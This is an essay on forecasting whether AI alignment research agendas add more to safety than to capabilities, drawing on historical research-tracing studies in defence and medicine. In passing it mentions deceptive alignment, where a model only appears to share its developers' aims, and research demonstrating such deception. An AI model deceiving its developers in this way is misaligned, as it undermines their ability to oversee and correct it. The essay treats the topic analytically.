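# Can anyone forecast which research directions will benefit AI safety more than AI capabilities?

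## What would have to be forecast

AI safety research is technical work that aims to lower the chance of AI systems causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Much of it concerns alignment, which *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes as making AI systems act as their developer intends. An alignment agenda is a sustained line of such work, such as interpretability, the attempt to find out what goes on inside a trained model. Capabilities are what a system can do, such as answering questions correctly, writing working code or carrying out a long plan. The two kinds of research overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully may also make it a better product. Funders and safety researchers therefore look for work that adds more to safety than to capabilities.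 They have to choose before anyone has used the research, so they have to forecast its effects on both.

### From technologies to alignment agendas

The general policy behind this choice is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity might destroy itself or permanently lose its potential. Bostrom doubted that bans would work. He thought that with many independent states and limited surveillance, nobody could reliably stop a technology of large commercial value, and that a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating nanobots could destroy humanity. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order, so he argued that they should slow the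 dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, that meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics ahead of biological weapons. He considered a development that helped attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country got it first.

In the same passage, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that an early superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the gap between the arrival of dangerous nanotechnology and of defences against it. Safety funders who worry about the pace of AI now use his principle to reach the opposite conclusion. People can apply the principle only after deciding which technologies are dangerous, and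 it gives little help with that decision.

Ten years later, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence explosion*, applied the comparison within AI. They thought human-level AI might quickly lead to vastly superhuman AI, and they recommended ways to raise the odds of a controlled transition relative to an uncontrolled one. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues have since developed Bostrom's idea into a taxonomy of technologies. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied the comparison to individual papers, which is more directly relevant to choosing among alignment agendas.

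Hendrycks and Mazeika imagine a researcher who starts from model A and wants a better score on some measure of safety. Model B scores higher on safety but no higher on general capabilities, such as reasoning or accuracy on ordinary tasks. Model C scores higher on both. The overall effect of C is unclear, because a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. They call C's unintended gain in general ability a capability externality. They ask researchers to measure how a new method affects both safety and capability, and to show that it improves the balance between them. They also supply a checklist of questions. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on making the inner workings of models transparent, includes answers to similar questions, such as whether the work advances tasks usually considered capabilities research and whether it improves safety only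 as a consequence of improving something else. One entry describes a harm that no benchmark would measure, which is that companies or countries may race harder if people worry less about deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

All this helps only once a method exists, because a funder deciding whether to pay for the work has no model B or C to measure.

The funder also cannot rely on whether a topic sounds like safety. Truthfulness sounds like a safety goal, but Hendrycks and Mazeika break it into accuracy, calibration (being confident in proportion to being right) and honesty, and raising accuracy is capabilities work. Modelling what users want also overlaps with capabilities, because users prefer smarter models. More generally, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that alignment difficulties may hold capabilities back, since people cannot make good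 use of an unsafe or uncontrollable system, so solving those difficulties may also advance capabilities. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. It began as a safety technique and made chatbots more helpful, and people still dispute its net effect.

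### Basic research and its unexpected uses

Doubts about forecasting the uses of research are much older than AI. Vannevar Bush, who directed the United States Office of Scientific Research and Development during the Second World War, wrote *Science: The Endless Frontier* in 1945, and the report shaped American science funding for decades. *Embracing complexity* (Wilson, 2014) quotes its definitions of basic and applied research. Basic research is "performed without thought of practical ends" and yields general knowledge of nature, while applied research supplies complete answers to particular practical problems. Bush held that many of the most important discoveries came from experiments undertaken for very different purposes. He concluded that some fraction of basic research was statistically certain to prove highly useful, but that no one could accurately predict which projects would make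 up that fraction.

Bush's own example was penicillin, which Alexander Fleming found in a mould that had contaminated his bacterial colonies (Farris 2020, *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms*). *Applied research won't flourish without basic science* (Lorsch, Tabak and Bertagnolli 2024) adds more recent cases. Barnett Rosenberg discovered the anticancer drug cisplatin while studying the effect of electric fields on dividing bacteria. CRISPR, a system that protects bacteria against viruses, is now the basis of a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. Lorsch and colleagues, all senior figures at the US National Institutes of Health, conclude like Bush that nobody can tell in advance which lines of inquiry will matter, and that a funder should spread its money widely.

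These stories are weak evidence about forecasting. Each entered the literature because something surprising and valuable came of it. The people who tell them don't count the projects that led nowhere, or those that led where their proposers said they would, so the stories show that surprises happen, but not how often. The claim was also politically useful. Donald Stokes, a scholar of science policy, argues in *Completing the Bush Model* that scientists in 1945 wanted to keep government funding but reduce government control, and that Bush's view of basic research served both aims. That doesn't make the claim false, but it may explain why people repeated it for so long without measuring it.

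Stokes's second complaint, which matters more for AI, was that Bush put basic and applied research at opposite ends of a line, which leaves no place for Louis Pasteur. Pasteur wanted both to understand disease at the most fundamental level and to stop milk and wine from spoiling. Stokes instead asked two separate questions, whether research seeks fundamental understanding and whether it has a use in view, and called work that does both use-inspired basic research. *RIP*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology that rejects the whole dichotomy, further objects that the labels record only a researcher's motive at the start, and that what counts is how others take the work up over decades. Much alignment research is use-inspired basic research. Interpretability researchers, for example, want to understand neural networks because they hope to make them safe.

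So Bush's claim applies only in part. Research with a stated purpose should be easier to forecast than research without one, at least in its first application, but it can still produce results nobody was looking for. Thomas Edison, who according to Stokes allowed his staff no time to consider the deeper meaning of their results, once noted an odd effect in a heated filament and moved on. Stokes suggests that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had followed it up.

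A larger difference is that someone choosing among alignment agendas has to consider that an unforeseen use could be harmful. Bush saw unforeseen uses as a bonus, so he advised funding research broadly and waiting. His advice depends on surprises being good on balance, which is in dispute when the surprise is a more powerful AI system.

### Four questions inside one forecast

A forecast that some agenda will help safety more than capability bundles together four questions:

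1. Will the work succeed?
2. Will anyone adopt it?
3. For what will they use it?
4. Would it have happened anyway?

Delaney and colleagues give funders a similar list of questions: how promising an approach is, whether it brings other benefits, whether it could do harm, and whether a given institution is well placed to support it. Most of their study concerns what AI companies would do without outside money.

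Delaney and colleagues say that success is hard to predict in any science, and suggest that funders should often back long shots that would be very valuable if they succeeded. In alignment, success can be hard to recognise even afterwards. One good demonstration is enough to show that a system has a capability. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts this with alignment, where researchers must show what a system cannot be made to do, including under attack and in conditions that the evaluation never covered. This also makes forecasts of success in alignment hard to score.

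Whether developers adopt a safety method depends heavily on how much capability they lose by using it. *Law Informs Code* (2022), which proposes using law to align AI, discusses this loss, known as the "alignment tax". Organisations under competition may refuse to accept it, but they will readily adopt a safer system that also performs better. This makes it hard to choose which research to pursue, because the performance gain that gets a safety method into real products is often what makes the method advance capabilities too, and a method that adds nothing to capabilities may go unused.

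A forecast would also have to cover how people will use a method. A technique for learning human preferences could make a model refuse dangerous requests, but it could also improve a recommender or advertising system. Companies were using human feedback for such purposes before developers applied it to language models.

The last question is what the counterfactual effect would be, meaning the difference between the world with the research and the world without it. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-nine per cent were on enhancing human feedback and 24 per cent on mechanistic interpretability. One was on "model organisms", small deliberate demonstrations of deception and similar faults, and none were on the safety of many AI systems interacting. The count leaves out unpublished work,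 which is a real gap because companies have commercial reasons to keep useful methods to themselves. Even so, an outside funder would probably change more by paying for work on model organisms than for another paper on human feedback.

The same reasoning applies to harm. If a rival laboratory would have found a capability gain three months later, the safety researcher who stumbled on it is responsible for only those three months. *Law Informs Code* argues that advances in legal understanding that no other group was about to make are probably not material causes of faster AI timelines. This holds only if other groups' lack of interest is a sign that the advance has little value for capabilities. Sometimes it is, but other groups may also have overlooked a useful advance. In that case the researcher who makes it is responsible for all of its effects, because nobody else would have done the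 work.

Forecasts that bundle so much together can fail in different ways. A surprise of result occurs when the work unexpectedly succeeds or fails. For example, physicists studying electricity in very thin layers of semiconductor found what looked like a particle with a third of the electron's charge, which people had thought indivisible. A surprise of use occurs when people apply the work to something the forecast didn't include, as they did with CRISPR. A surprise of sign occurs when the net effect on safety is the opposite of the forecast. One kind of surprise can occur without the others. People may use a method in a way nobody predicted, and it may still do about as much good as its funders hoped. Another method may do just what its inventors said but also add so much capability that the world ends up less safe.

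### The sign of the net effect

A simple formula makes it easier to see which errors matter. Call the differential benefit D, the safety gained from a piece of research minus the harm from the capability gains it causes. Then

D = p(s − wc)

where p is the chance that the work succeeds and people adopt it, s is the gain in safety if they do, c is the gain in capability, and w is the harm that one unit of capability does, in the same units as s. Both s and c count only the difference from what would have happened anyway.

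Suppose a project has p = 0.3, s = 10 and w = 1. Its proposers foresee a capability gain of 2, so D = 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 2.4, which makes it a good project. If there is also a chance q that the work yields an unforeseen capability gain of 20, the expected capability gain becomes 2 + 20q, and D becomes 0.3 × (8 − 20q). The table gives D for several values of q, at w = 1 and at two other values of w.

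| Chance q of the unforeseen gain | Expected capability gain | D if w = 0.5 | D if w = 1 | D if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | +2.7 | +2.4 | +1.8 |
| 0.2 | 6 | +2.1 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.4 | 10 | +1.5 | 0 | −3.0 |
| 0.6 | 14 | +0.9 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

With w = 1, the project is worth funding at q = 0.2, worthless at 0.4 and harmful at 0.6. The sign of D therefore depends on q, the number the proposers are least able to estimate, because it is the chance of something they have not thought of.

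The chance of success, p, multiplies everything else in D, so it changes the size of D but never its sign. At q = 0.6, raising p from 0.3 to 0.9 takes D from −1.2 to −3.6, so better odds of success make a bad project worse. Skill at predicting which experiments will work therefore helps to rank projects already known to be good, but it helps little in identifying them.

That result assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that a project which fails at its safety aim also yields no capability gain. Researchers can miss their goal and still publish a training trick that others adopt. If the capability gain arrives whether or not the safety gain does, then D = ps − wc. The invented project now has an expected safety gain of 3 and an expected capability gain of 2 + 20q, so with w = 1 it breaks even at q = 0.05 instead of 0.4. The sign of D can now depend on p, and projects that are unlikely to succeed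 look much worse than they do to a funder who counts only the payoff.

The value of w is partly a forecast and partly a judgement about what makes AI dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives one reason to think w is positive. Safety research raises the level of capability that people can handle safely, while frontier research pushes capability towards that level. If the frontier moves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI systems in safety work before the next one replaces it. Bostrom's position in 2002 was that superintelligence should come early because it would reduce other risks. This implies a negative w, which would make a capability externality count in a project's favour.

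Some researchers take an intermediate view, that they can't study long-term safety problems without more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require more capable models, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. If the second claim is right, a safety researcher who accidentally advances capabilities also makes less difference than the size of the advance suggests, so c should be smaller.

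Nobody can determine q from a single proposal. The closest thing to evidence is a base rate of surprise, which is the share of research lines in a defined set whose outcomes differed from the forecasts made at the start. Measuring it requires choosing the set before knowing the outcomes and having the original forecasts in writing.

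## Studies that trace inventions back to their research

In the 1960s and 1970s, three groups of American researchers tried to replace stories like the one about penicillin with counts. They used backward tracing, starting from a finished invention and listing the earlier research it depended on. The group at the Defense Department concluded that recent science done for its own sake had contributed almost nothing directly to its weapons. The other two groups, one working for the National Science Foundation and one in medicine, concluded that most of the research behind the inventions they studied was basic. Officials read these counts as evidence of which kind of research is more likely to lead to useful inventions.

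### Three counts

The first count came from *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), a study by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. The US military had spent about $10 billion on research between 1945 and 1963, and administrators had begun to ask whether this spending was necessary. Raymond Isenson, the Army colonel who directed the project, sent teams of scientists and engineers to examine 20 weapon systems and pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. The teams looked in each one for science or technology that its predecessor had lacked. They asked the engineers who had used an idea where they got it, then asked that source the same question, and continued until they reached the person who first had the idea.

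They counted "events", each of which was the appearance of a novel idea together with the work that first tested it. For example, five to seven events, including a better steel and a way of welding aluminium, made the new howitzer lighter than the old one and increased its range by about 40%. Getting from Minuteman I to Minuteman II took about 50 events. Altogether the teams documented 710 events and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Even the science was mostly practical in origin, since in 98% of those cases the scientist was responding to a known problem. People usually quote the share of undirected science, meaning science done only to extend knowledge, as 0.3% of all events, or about two of the 710.

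The second count, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, was a reply to the first. Researchers at the IIT Research Institute traced five innovations for the National Science Foundation: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). They divided the events behind these innovations into development work, mission-oriented research and non-mission research, which was done for understanding, without special regard to its application. About 70% of the events were non-mission research. They traced ferrites from crystal chemistry in 1895, through telephone engineering, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, to the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

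Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps extended the method to medicine in *Scientific basis for the support of biomedical science* (1976). They objected to politicians applying a result about weapons to medical research. President Lyndon Johnson had said in 1966 that a great deal of basic research had been done and that it was time "to zero in on the targets".

Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, reconstruct how Comroe and Dripps traced ten medical advances back to the research behind them. Forty physicians listed important advances in treating the heart and lungs, and another 40 to 50 specialists voted to select the top ten. With the help of 144 consultants, Comroe and Dripps then identified 137 "essential bodies of knowledge" behind those advances. For open-heart surgery, these ranged from blood typing to wound healing. They examined about 4,000 articles and chose 529 as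 key. In 41% of the key articles, the author showed no interest in any disease, and 62% of the entries in Comroe and Dripps's classification were basic research.

| Study | Reported to | Traced back from | Counted | Share of basic or undirected work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | US Defense Department | 20 weapon systems | 710 events | 9% science, about 0.3% undirected science |
| TRACES | National Science Foundation | 5 new civilian technologies | Research and development events | About 70% non-mission |
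| Comroe and Dripps | National Heart and Lung Institute | 10 clinical advances | 529 key articles | 41% not clinically oriented, 62% basic |

### Why the shares differ so much

The usual explanation is that the studies looked back over different periods. Isenson's teams generally stopped at 1945, though they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935, and they treated anything older as background. Isenson acknowledged that engineers relied on older science they had learned as students, such as Newton's laws, Ohm's law and Maxwell's equations. He also noted that fewer than 16% of the technology events drew on science later than 1935. The rest came from nineteenth-century theory, trial and error, or inventions that needed no scientific explanation. TRACES set no such limit and went back as far as the 1850s.

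Their data allow a rough check on how much the window matters. Twenty years before the innovations appeared, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones had. If 70 of 100 events were non-mission and the other 30 all followed the mission-oriented timetable, someone who looked back only 20 years would find 21 non-mission events and about 19 others. The non-mission share would fall from 70% to 53%, or to 48% with a ten-year window. Those are large drops, but the shares are still far from Hindsight's figures, so the window can explain only part of the gap.

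The choice of inventions probably explains more. Isenson's teams studied upgrades and counted only what was new since the previous model, and a new missile uses mostly the same science as the old one. The TRACES researchers studied things that had not existed before and traced their history only up to their first introduction. Isenson expected a different pattern for the first atomic bomb, with a few events involving Einstein, Fermi and a few other physicists accounting for most of the result. The choice matters within medicine too. In the tables that Grant and colleagues reprint from Comroe and Dripps, the share of key articles with no clinical aim ranges from 16% for the prevention of polio to 56% for new diagnostic methods, so a different top ten would have changed the overall share.

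The groups also defined "basic" research differently. The 9% in Hindsight is based on the content of the work, and the 70% in TRACES is based on its motive. The 70% should instead be compared with the 0.3%, which depends on an unusually narrow definition. Isenson called research undirected only if it was not clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by a mission-oriented agency. A physicist's research on electrons in solids would therefore count as directed if it was part of a Navy programme, even if the physicist's only motive was curiosity.

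Comroe and Dripps erred in the other direction by calling research basic whenever the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, whatever the reason for wanting to know. Of the 567 entries in their classification (some articles fell into more than one category), 37% were basic research with no clinical aim and 25% were basic research with a clinical aim. The second group is what Stokes called use-inspired basic research. Only the first group meets Bush's definition, so by that definition the share of basic research would be 37% instead of 62%.

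All three groups counted items as if each mattered equally. Isenson defended this for weapons by arguing that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors were large and leaky and the power came from lead storage batteries. Since the computer needs every part, he argued, all the events behind a single system have essentially equal value.

This shows that each event was necessary, but not that it had a large counterfactual effect, since several firms may have been about to make a better capacitor. The count also depends on how finely the tracer divides the work, and engineering divides easily into many small steps. If the invention of the transistor were one of the 64 or so scientific events, counting it as 100 events instead of one would raise science's share from 9% to 20%.

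Finally, each sponsor got an answer that suited it. The Defense Department learned that it had paid, directly or through its contractors, for the work behind 94% of the events. Non-mission research, which the National Science Foundation mainly funded, turned out to lie at the origin of all five innovations. The choice of inventions and definitions was enough to produce these results without anyone falsifying anything. There was also more direct pressure. Daniel Greenberg, a journalist at *Science*, reported in 1966 that a draft of the first Hindsight report had called the contribution of recent undirected science very small. After the National Science Foundation and the White House's science office expressed concern, the Defense Department changed the passage to say that science contributed most when the effort was "oriented".

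### The attempt to repeat Comroe and Dripps

Richard Smith, then an assistant editor at the *British Medical Journal*, called the medical study unscientific in *Comroe and Dripps revisited* (1987). Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose the physicians and specialists, how many of them replied, or how they counted the votes. Smith wanted bigger and better studies, and complained that nobody had done them.

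Grant and colleagues studied advances in the intensive care of newborn babies. To rank the advances, they sent a questionnaire to 1,758 people who worked in the field in Britain, and 45% replied. The top three were mechanical ventilation, replacement surfactant (a substance that stops a premature baby's lungs from collapsing) and antenatal steroids, which doctors give to a mother before a premature birth to speed up the growth of the baby's lungs. The researchers added intravenous feeding and ultrasound after talking to their sponsors.

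They then could not decide what counts as essential knowledge. A strict definition gave every advance the same history, from a basic discovery through animal experiments to human trials, but with a looser one they could find no boundary. For example, doctors had known about antenatal steroids for years, but adopted them widely only after a statistical analysis combined the results of earlier trials. Under the looser definition, the statistics needed to combine trials counted as essential to the care of newborn babies, along with much other knowledge.

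Grant and colleagues also could not find a repeatable way of deciding which papers were key. Comroe and Dripps had asked outside reviewers to choose key articles from 42 of their lists. The reviewers picked an average of 8.4 articles per list, compared with 6.7 for Comroe and Dripps, and no one reported how much the two selections overlapped. Grant and colleagues concluded that the original study, as reported, was not "repeatable, reliable or valid".

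They used citations instead. For each of the five advances, they collected papers from 1995 to 1999, listed everything those papers cited, and kept the most cited 5% as the second generation. They repeated this until they had four generations, and classified each paper by its journal's category, which ranged from clinical observation to basic research. They report that after four generations, between 2% and 21% of the research was basic.

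The replacement number is also fragile. In the study's own table, 23% of the oldest generation of papers on antenatal steroids were basic research, so the range should be slightly wider. A more serious problem is that over a third of the papers appeared in journals that had no label. Of the 215 oldest papers on surfactant, 45 were in basic journals and 99 were in unlabelled ones. Leaving out the unlabelled papers raises the basic share from 21% to 39%.

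The share of basic research also rises in older generations, which for surfactant means from 8% in the newest to 14%, 16% and then 21% in the oldest. The median publication dates of the four generations span only 13 years, so tracing further back would probably have found more basic research. A citation is also weak evidence that one piece of work depended on another.

Grant and colleagues warn readers against making too much of their result, and they do not argue that funders should stop paying for basic research. The result didn't suit one of their sponsors, which counts in their favour. The Wellcome Trust, which helped to pay for the study and employed all three of them at the time, had been moving towards basic research. The share of its papers in basic journals had risen from 47% in 1989 to 58% in 1998.

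### Why a share of successes is not a forecast

Even if someone settled these disputes and showed that, say, 70% of the research behind useful inventions was basic, a funder with one grant still wouldn't know whether to give it to a basic or an applied project.

If 70 of the 100 key events behind some group of inventions came from basic papers and 30 came from applied papers, the chance that a given paper of either kind led to a key event would still depend on the total number of papers of that kind. If scientists had published 10,000 basic papers and 1,000 applied ones in the relevant fields, the chance would be 0.7% for a basic paper and 3% for an applied one. If they had published only 1,000 basic papers, the chance for a basic paper would be 7%.

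In the notation of probability, the funder wants P(success | basic), the chance of success given that the research is basic. Backward tracing supplies P(basic | success), the chance that a success was basic. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(success | basic) = P(basic | success) × P(success) / P(basic)

The last two terms are the overall success rate and the share of all research that is basic. Neither can be calculated from a list of successes, because both depend on counting the failures. Measuring them requires starting with the research and following all of it, as medical researchers have since done with promising laboratory findings.

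Isenson nearly made this mistake himself. The median scientific event had cost about $60,000 and the median technological one about $45,000. From these costs and the 91% to 9% split, he suggested as "one possible conclusion" that the budget for mathematics and the physical sciences should be about a tenth of the budget for weapons technology. He warned against applying this to the department's actual budget, whose categories did not match his. But his figures cover only events that succeeded, and a research budget also has to pay for work that leads nowhere. If one in 50 scientific projects produced something a weapon could use, compared with one in five technological projects, a one-to-ten budget would fund far fewer scientific events than he had counted.

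The same caution applies to the most commonly cited finding from Hindsight, that useful research starts from a defined problem. Sixty-one per cent of the events aimed at a particular weapon system, and another 27% at a more general technological need. More than 85% of the technological events came after a group working on applications had defined the problem. But these percentages depend on what the Defense Department funded, and Isenson says that it sponsored relatively little undirected research. If, for example, 95% of its projects began with a defined problem but only 85% of its successes did, the other projects would have had a higher success rate.

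Isenson did occasionally compare successes with the resources behind them. Universities, industry and the military's own laboratories each produced events in rough proportion to the research money they received, so the type of institution was little help in predicting which work would be useful. The US National Cancer Institute reached a similar conclusion when it traced thirteen advances in cancer research.

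The comparison most favourable to directed research is among the universities. About 75% of their events came from specialised centres, such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, or from other programmes with a clear mission. By Isenson's estimate, the centres received less than 25% of the universities' research money. These figures overstate the advantage of directed work, because the 75% includes events from mission-oriented programmes outside the centres, while the 25% excludes those programmes' funding. The ratio they imply, at least nine times as many events per dollar as other university research, is therefore too high by an unknown amount. The comparison also favours the centres because it measures usefulness to weapons over about two decades, which was their purpose.

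Backward tracing has a further limitation for someone choosing among alignment agendas, and counting failures would not remove it. All three groups started with inventions they considered valuable, so they had no occasion to record harm. Someone who traced a successful safety method back to its origins would list the research that contributed to it, but would not learn whether that research also made models more capable, because they would not be following its other effects. Backward tracing therefore can't estimate q, the chance of an unforeseen capability gain, even roughly.

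### Lead times and the limits of foresight

The studies are more informative about how long research takes to lead to an invention. Hindsight found that directed basic research was used in a weapon about nine years after the research was conceived, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. TRACES found that non-mission research events peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation. For the five medical advances that Grant and colleagues studied, four generations of papers spanned between 13 and 21 years.

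Nine years is probably too low as a general figure, because a team that looks back only to 1945 can't find a 30-year delay in a missile from 1960. The finding that undirected work took longer is more believable, since the military and civilian studies both reported it. The numbers are a poor guide to machine learning, where a developer can try a published method within days, but undirected work may still take longer there. If it does, a funder who expects dangerous systems within a decade has some reason to prefer work with a defined problem, whatever its chance of success per paper.

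But Isenson wrote that having a specific application did not seem sufficient for predicting whether anyone would use the research. He thought it mattered more that the scientist knew which engineers needed the result and that the engineers knew who was working on it. His impression came from successful cases, but it is plausible, so it seems worth asking alignment researchers which team at which developer would use their work. Such close contact would also speed up the use of any capability gain, a drawback Isenson had no reason to consider.

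Hindsight also contains something close to a test of forecasts. In at least three cases, the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 transport aircraft, the military began development after experts assured it that the necessary science and technology already existed. The experts were forecasting their own field a few years ahead, with a specification to work from, but the dates of the events showed that they were too optimistic. About 41% of the events behind Lance happened after its development had started, as did 60% of those behind Minuteman II. Isenson's explanation was that engineers judge a new system by extrapolating from the ones they know, so they have to guess more when the system is more advanced.

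Building a prototype first seems to have helped. The Navy prototyped its Mark 56 and 57 mines before committing to production, and it already had most of the new knowledge when full development began. Isenson estimated that systems without a prototype stage typically started development with three times as many unsolved problems. He had few systems to compare, and a mine is simpler than a missile, so prototyping may not explain the whole difference.

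Specialists did not always recognise good work either. Isenson looked at a sample of important scientific contributions by people who were not recognised experts at the time. Often, the researcher's peers knew about the work and disagreed sharply about its merit, and the researcher broke with them and found funding elsewhere. Isenson concluded that every field needs several independent funders. The sample can't show how often the peers were wrong, because it leaves out researchers who broke away and failed.

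Isenson started his study from the weapons because researchers, especially those doing more basic work, seldom knew of many of the eventual applications of their research. He believed that more than 80% of the events had also contributed to at least three applications outside the 20 systems. Most of these applications were probably similar weapons, which would have surprised few people. He found only a few cases of a use that the researcher had not considered, too few to analyse statistically. In one, steelmakers adopted a method of melting titanium and uranium.

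Antenatal steroids show how slowly an unexpected use of research can develop. In 1969 the physiologist Graham Liggins published experiments on what triggers labour in sheep. He noticed that lambs born too early after a dose of steroids had well-aerated lungs, while many untreated lambs died because they couldn't breathe. Grant and colleagues say that nobody could have predicted the eventual benefit when he did the work. But Liggins and a colleague published a trial in human mothers in 1972, and the treatment did not become widespread until about 1999. The benefit was therefore unpredictable only for the first three years, and anyone could have read about the new use during most of the 27 years before it became widespread.

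## Studies that follow research forward

Forward tracking includes the research that led nowhere, which backward tracing leaves out. The investigator selects projects without regard to how they turned out, for example by taking every grant an agency awarded in a certain year, and records what became of each one. The share of projects that succeeded gives the chance of success directly.

In *The Relative Contributions of NIH and Private Sector Funding to the Approval*, Schulthess, Bowen and colleagues (2022) traced 23,230 grants that six institutes of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded in 2000, and found 8,126 patents linked to them. Only 135 of those patents belonged to the 41 therapies that reached clinical trials by 2021. Regulators approved 18 of these therapies, or about one for every 1,300 grants. An investigator who started from the approved therapies would have missed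 the other 23 and all the grants that contributed to no therapy.

The ratio is not a failure rate, because many of the grants weren't meant to produce a drug and the search could find only contributions that led to a patent. The lead author works for a consultancy, and the article takes the drug industry's side in a dispute over who deserves credit for new medicines. But that dispute is mainly about money, and the count of therapies doesn't depend on who is right.

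Calculating a base rate of surprise requires written forecasts. None of the medical studies below had them, so each team used a substitute, such as a promise in a paper or the topic of a grant.

### Promises in leading journals

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2003) searched six major basic science journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, for articles from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new way of treating or preventing disease. It found 101 and followed them until October 2002. By then, 27 of the promised technologies had reached at least one published randomised trial, and 19 had at least one trial with a favourable result. Five were licensed for clinical use, and doctors used only one of those extensively for its licensed purpose.

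The rates are imprecise because there were so few successes. Five out of 101 is statistically compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%. The follow-up lasted roughly 20 years, and some research takes longer than that to be put to use. But technologies that had no published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to have one later, so a longer follow-up would probably have added few successes.

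If each promise was a forecast that doctors would one day have a licensed treatment, about 95% of the forecasts had failed by 2002, though the scientists probably meant only that a treatment might follow. Someone who gave every finding a 5% chance of leading to a licence would have been well calibrated, and someone who always predicted no licence would have been right 95% of the time. The high failure rate therefore doesn't show that research is unpredictable. Forecasters need to know the rate, but they can't use it to pick out the five findings that will succeed.

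Industry involvement in the original paper was the strongest predictor of clinical testing. When an author worked for a company, the technology moved into clinical testing about eight times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 19. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, a later review, puts the effect at tenfold for industry authors and threefold for industry support. Companies may have sped up the work, or they may have joined projects that were already close to use. A forecaster can use the correlation either way, but a funder who recruits a company to a project gains only if companies speed up the work. The finding also fits Isenson's impression from the weapons study that engineers use research when its author knows who needs it.

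The same review describes a field in which people ignored the evidence they had from animal experiments when choosing which treatments to test in humans. Researchers had tested 1,026 treatments for acute stroke in animals. Those that went on to human testing had reduced the area of dead brain tissue by about as much as those that did not.

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues looked only for trials and clinical uses relevant to the original promise. A finding that failed as a drug but became a standard laboratory tool would count as a failure, so their figures don't measure how often research turns out to be useful for something else.

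### Papers outside the topic of their grants

That question has divided American medical funders since the 1940s. Patients' groups and members of Congress ask for money for particular diseases, assuming that research on a disease mostly helps people who have it. NIH officials have replied that such research often helps others. In 1946, the first head of the NIH's grants programme argued that the "bypaths" of an investigation often lead to more important findings than its main line of research.

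*Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) measured how often grants lead to papers on other topics. Since 2008 the NIH has assigned its grants standard categories, such as breast cancer, genetics or clinical research, with an average of about six per grant. It doesn't categorise the resulting papers, so Aslan and colleagues trained a text classifier on grant abstracts and their NIH categories, then used it to categorise the papers' abstracts. They tested the classifier on grants held back from training. For the median grant, 80% of the categories assigned by either the classifier or the NIH were assigned by both.

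Their sample was 90,962 grants that began between 2008 and 2016, worth $94.1 billion. Because a paper can come from several grants, they counted pairs of one grant and one paper, 1,251,826 in all. They called a category unexpected if the classifier gave it to the paper but the NIH had not given it to the grant. 70% of papers had at least one unexpected category. Some categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so Aslan and colleagues also merged the 283 categories into 32 groups, which lowered the share to 58%. For the average paper, 40% of the categories were unexpected, or 33% after merging.

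Only 13% of papers, or 11% after merging, had no category in common with their grant. A funder who just wants some research on the chosen topic will therefore be disappointed by about one paper in eight, but one who needs to foresee everything a paper will be relevant to will be wrong about most papers. Funders of alignment research need this second kind of foresight, because alignment research can also advance capabilities.

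#### How reliable the categories are

To check the method, two experts categorised a random sample of disease-focused grants by hand, along with one paper from each. They used the International Classification of Diseases and didn't know which paper belonged to which grant. The classifier had found an unexpected disease in 19 of the 38 usable pairs, and the experts agreed about 18 of them. The experts also found an unexpected disease in 4 of the 19 pairs where the classifier had found none, which brought their total to 22. The sample is small, and the check covered only disease categories, not broader ones such as genetics or bioengineering.

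Aslan and colleagues also estimated how many unexpected categories were mistakes. They measured the classifier's error rate for each category, randomly deleted unexpected categories at that rate, and repeated this 100 times. On average, the share of papers with an unexpected category fell from 70% to 66%, or from 58% to 55% after merging.

This correction is probably too small. A wrong category is more likely than a right one to be missing from the grant, so the error rate is higher among the unexpected categories. Suppose a paper has ten categories, of which four are unexpected and two are wrong. The overall error rate is 20%, so the procedure deletes about one of the four. If both wrong categories are among the four, it should delete two. The procedure also errs in the other direction, by ignoring unexpected categories that the classifier missed. The experts' results suggest that this second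 error matters at least as much for diseases, but nobody has checked the other categories by hand.

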